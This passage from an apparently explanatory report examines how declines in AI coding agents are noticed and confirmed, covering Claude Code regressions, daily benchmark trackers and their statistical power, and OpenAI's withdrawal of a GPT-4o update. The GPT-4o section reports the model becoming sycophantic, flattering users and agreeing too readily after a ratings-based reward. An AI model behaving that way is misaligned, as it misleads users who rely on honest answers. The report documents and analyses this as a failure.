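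The fault also affected some users repeatedly and others not at all, because once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, its later messages tended to go there too. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

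In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. GPT-4o was a chat model, not an agent, but the case shows that a measure can look favourable even when a change is harmful.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its evaluations before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

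Because the A/B test assigned users at random, it could show that they preferred the new version. But it did not measure whether the new version's answers were good for them, which mattered more.

OpenAI later suggested that several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to make the updated model sycophantic. Withdrawing the update confirmed that the new version was responsible, but it couldn't show which training change had caused the problem.

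### Public daily trackers

Some outsiders now test coding agents every day and publish the results. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software problems. MarginLab doesn't use a harness of its own, so changes to Anthropic's harness can affect the results.

The tracker reports a change as significant if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of runs. The last column gives the fall it would detect 80% of the time, if the baseline were known exactly:

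| Runs | Period | Alarm threshold | Fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | 13.8 points | About 20 points |
| 350 | One week | 4.8 points | About 7 points |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | 2.3 points | About 3 points |

This tracker would probably have missed two of Anthropic's three changes. The brevity instruction lasted four days, during which the tracker would have made 200 runs. If the instruction lowered the pass rate by three points, a test on those runs would have had about a one in seven chance of detecting the fall. The deletion error would not have appeared unless a task included an hour's pause.

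The tracker had time for about 1,700 runs while the default effort was lower, so it had a reasonable chance of detecting a fall of three or four points. *Claude Regressions*, a brief summary of online reports, gives MarginLab's average as 57% in March and 55% later in the spring. That fall is smaller than the tracker's four-week threshold, but this doesn't show that the agent was stable, because March included most of the period with lower effort.

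The same summary reports that the model's score on another benchmark, from BridgeMind, fell from 87.6% to 73.3% by 12 April, even when the benchmark called the API directly, without a harness. Anthropic's three changes can't explain this fall. Without knowing the number of questions or repeated runs, we can't tell whether the cause was chance, a change to the benchmark or something that Anthropic did not report.

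People can easily match a decline to the wrong cause. In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a significant fall of about four points over a month. A member of the Claude Code team then reported a harness fault that had lasted from 26 to 28 January. A two-day fault would have to reduce the pass rate by about 60 points on those days to lower the monthly average by four, so this one probably explains little of the fall.

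More runs would help, but they are expensive. MarginLab estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100–150 at API prices. A co-creator of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks at least five times a day, which would cost about $3,000–4,500 a day at the same price per run.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes another tracker that uses SWE-Bench-Pro. Its baseline for each new model is the median daily pass rate in the first 14 days after release. Claude Code's baseline rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown credits the new model, but Anthropic had also raised the default effort for Opus 4.7 to a level above "high", so part of the gain may have come from that change.

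Claude Code's daily pass rate fell to about 52% after about a month near 65%, a drop Brown reports as significant at the 5% level. He describes it as a real decline, but his post doesn't give the number of tasks or a confirmed cause. A test at that level, repeated daily for 95 days, would produce about five false alarms for an unchanged agent, so this drop could be one of them. Brown also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because he sells access to competing models and recommends being able to switch between them.

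OpenAI's Codex had baselines of 58%, 54% and 56% with three successive models. Brown concludes that the new versions were no better, but the figures show at most that their average pass rates on these tasks were similar. Agents with nearly equal pass rates can still work in very different ways, as the comparison of GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 showed.

### Who noticed, and what confirmed the cause?

| Case | Who noticed first | Signal | Time until the fix | What confirmed the cause |
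|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Users | The agent seemed less intelligent | 34 days | Anthropic already knew about the change |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Users | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits | 15 days | Engineers found the error in the code |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | Anthropic, during an investigation prompted by users | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 4 days | Testing the prompt with lines removed |
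| Anthropic's serving faults, 2025 | Users | Worse answers and faulty tool calls | 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1; about a month for misdirected requests | Engineers traced the faults to the serving software |
| GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI staff | Flattery | 3 days until the withdrawal began | The old version did not have the problem; the cause in training is less certain |
| Decline in Vanik's logs | One user | Fewer reads per edit, more interruptions | Not resolved | No public confirmation |
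| Alarm on Brown's tracker | The tracker | A lower pass rate | Not resolved | No public confirmation |

Public cases probably overstate how often users are the first to notice. If a company's monitoring catches a fault before many customers see it, the company has little reason to publish an account of it. Complaints are also a poor measure of how often agents get worse, because people may complain after a run of bad luck even when the agent hasn't changed.

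Customers could have investigated Claude Code themselves by running the same tasks at medium and high effort, since they could change that setting. Anthropic released its fixes in numbered versions, so a customer who had kept an older version could probably also have compared it with the new one on the same tasks. But customers could have found the deletion error only if some of the tasks included a pause of more than an hour, followed by a question that depended on the agent's earlier reasoning.
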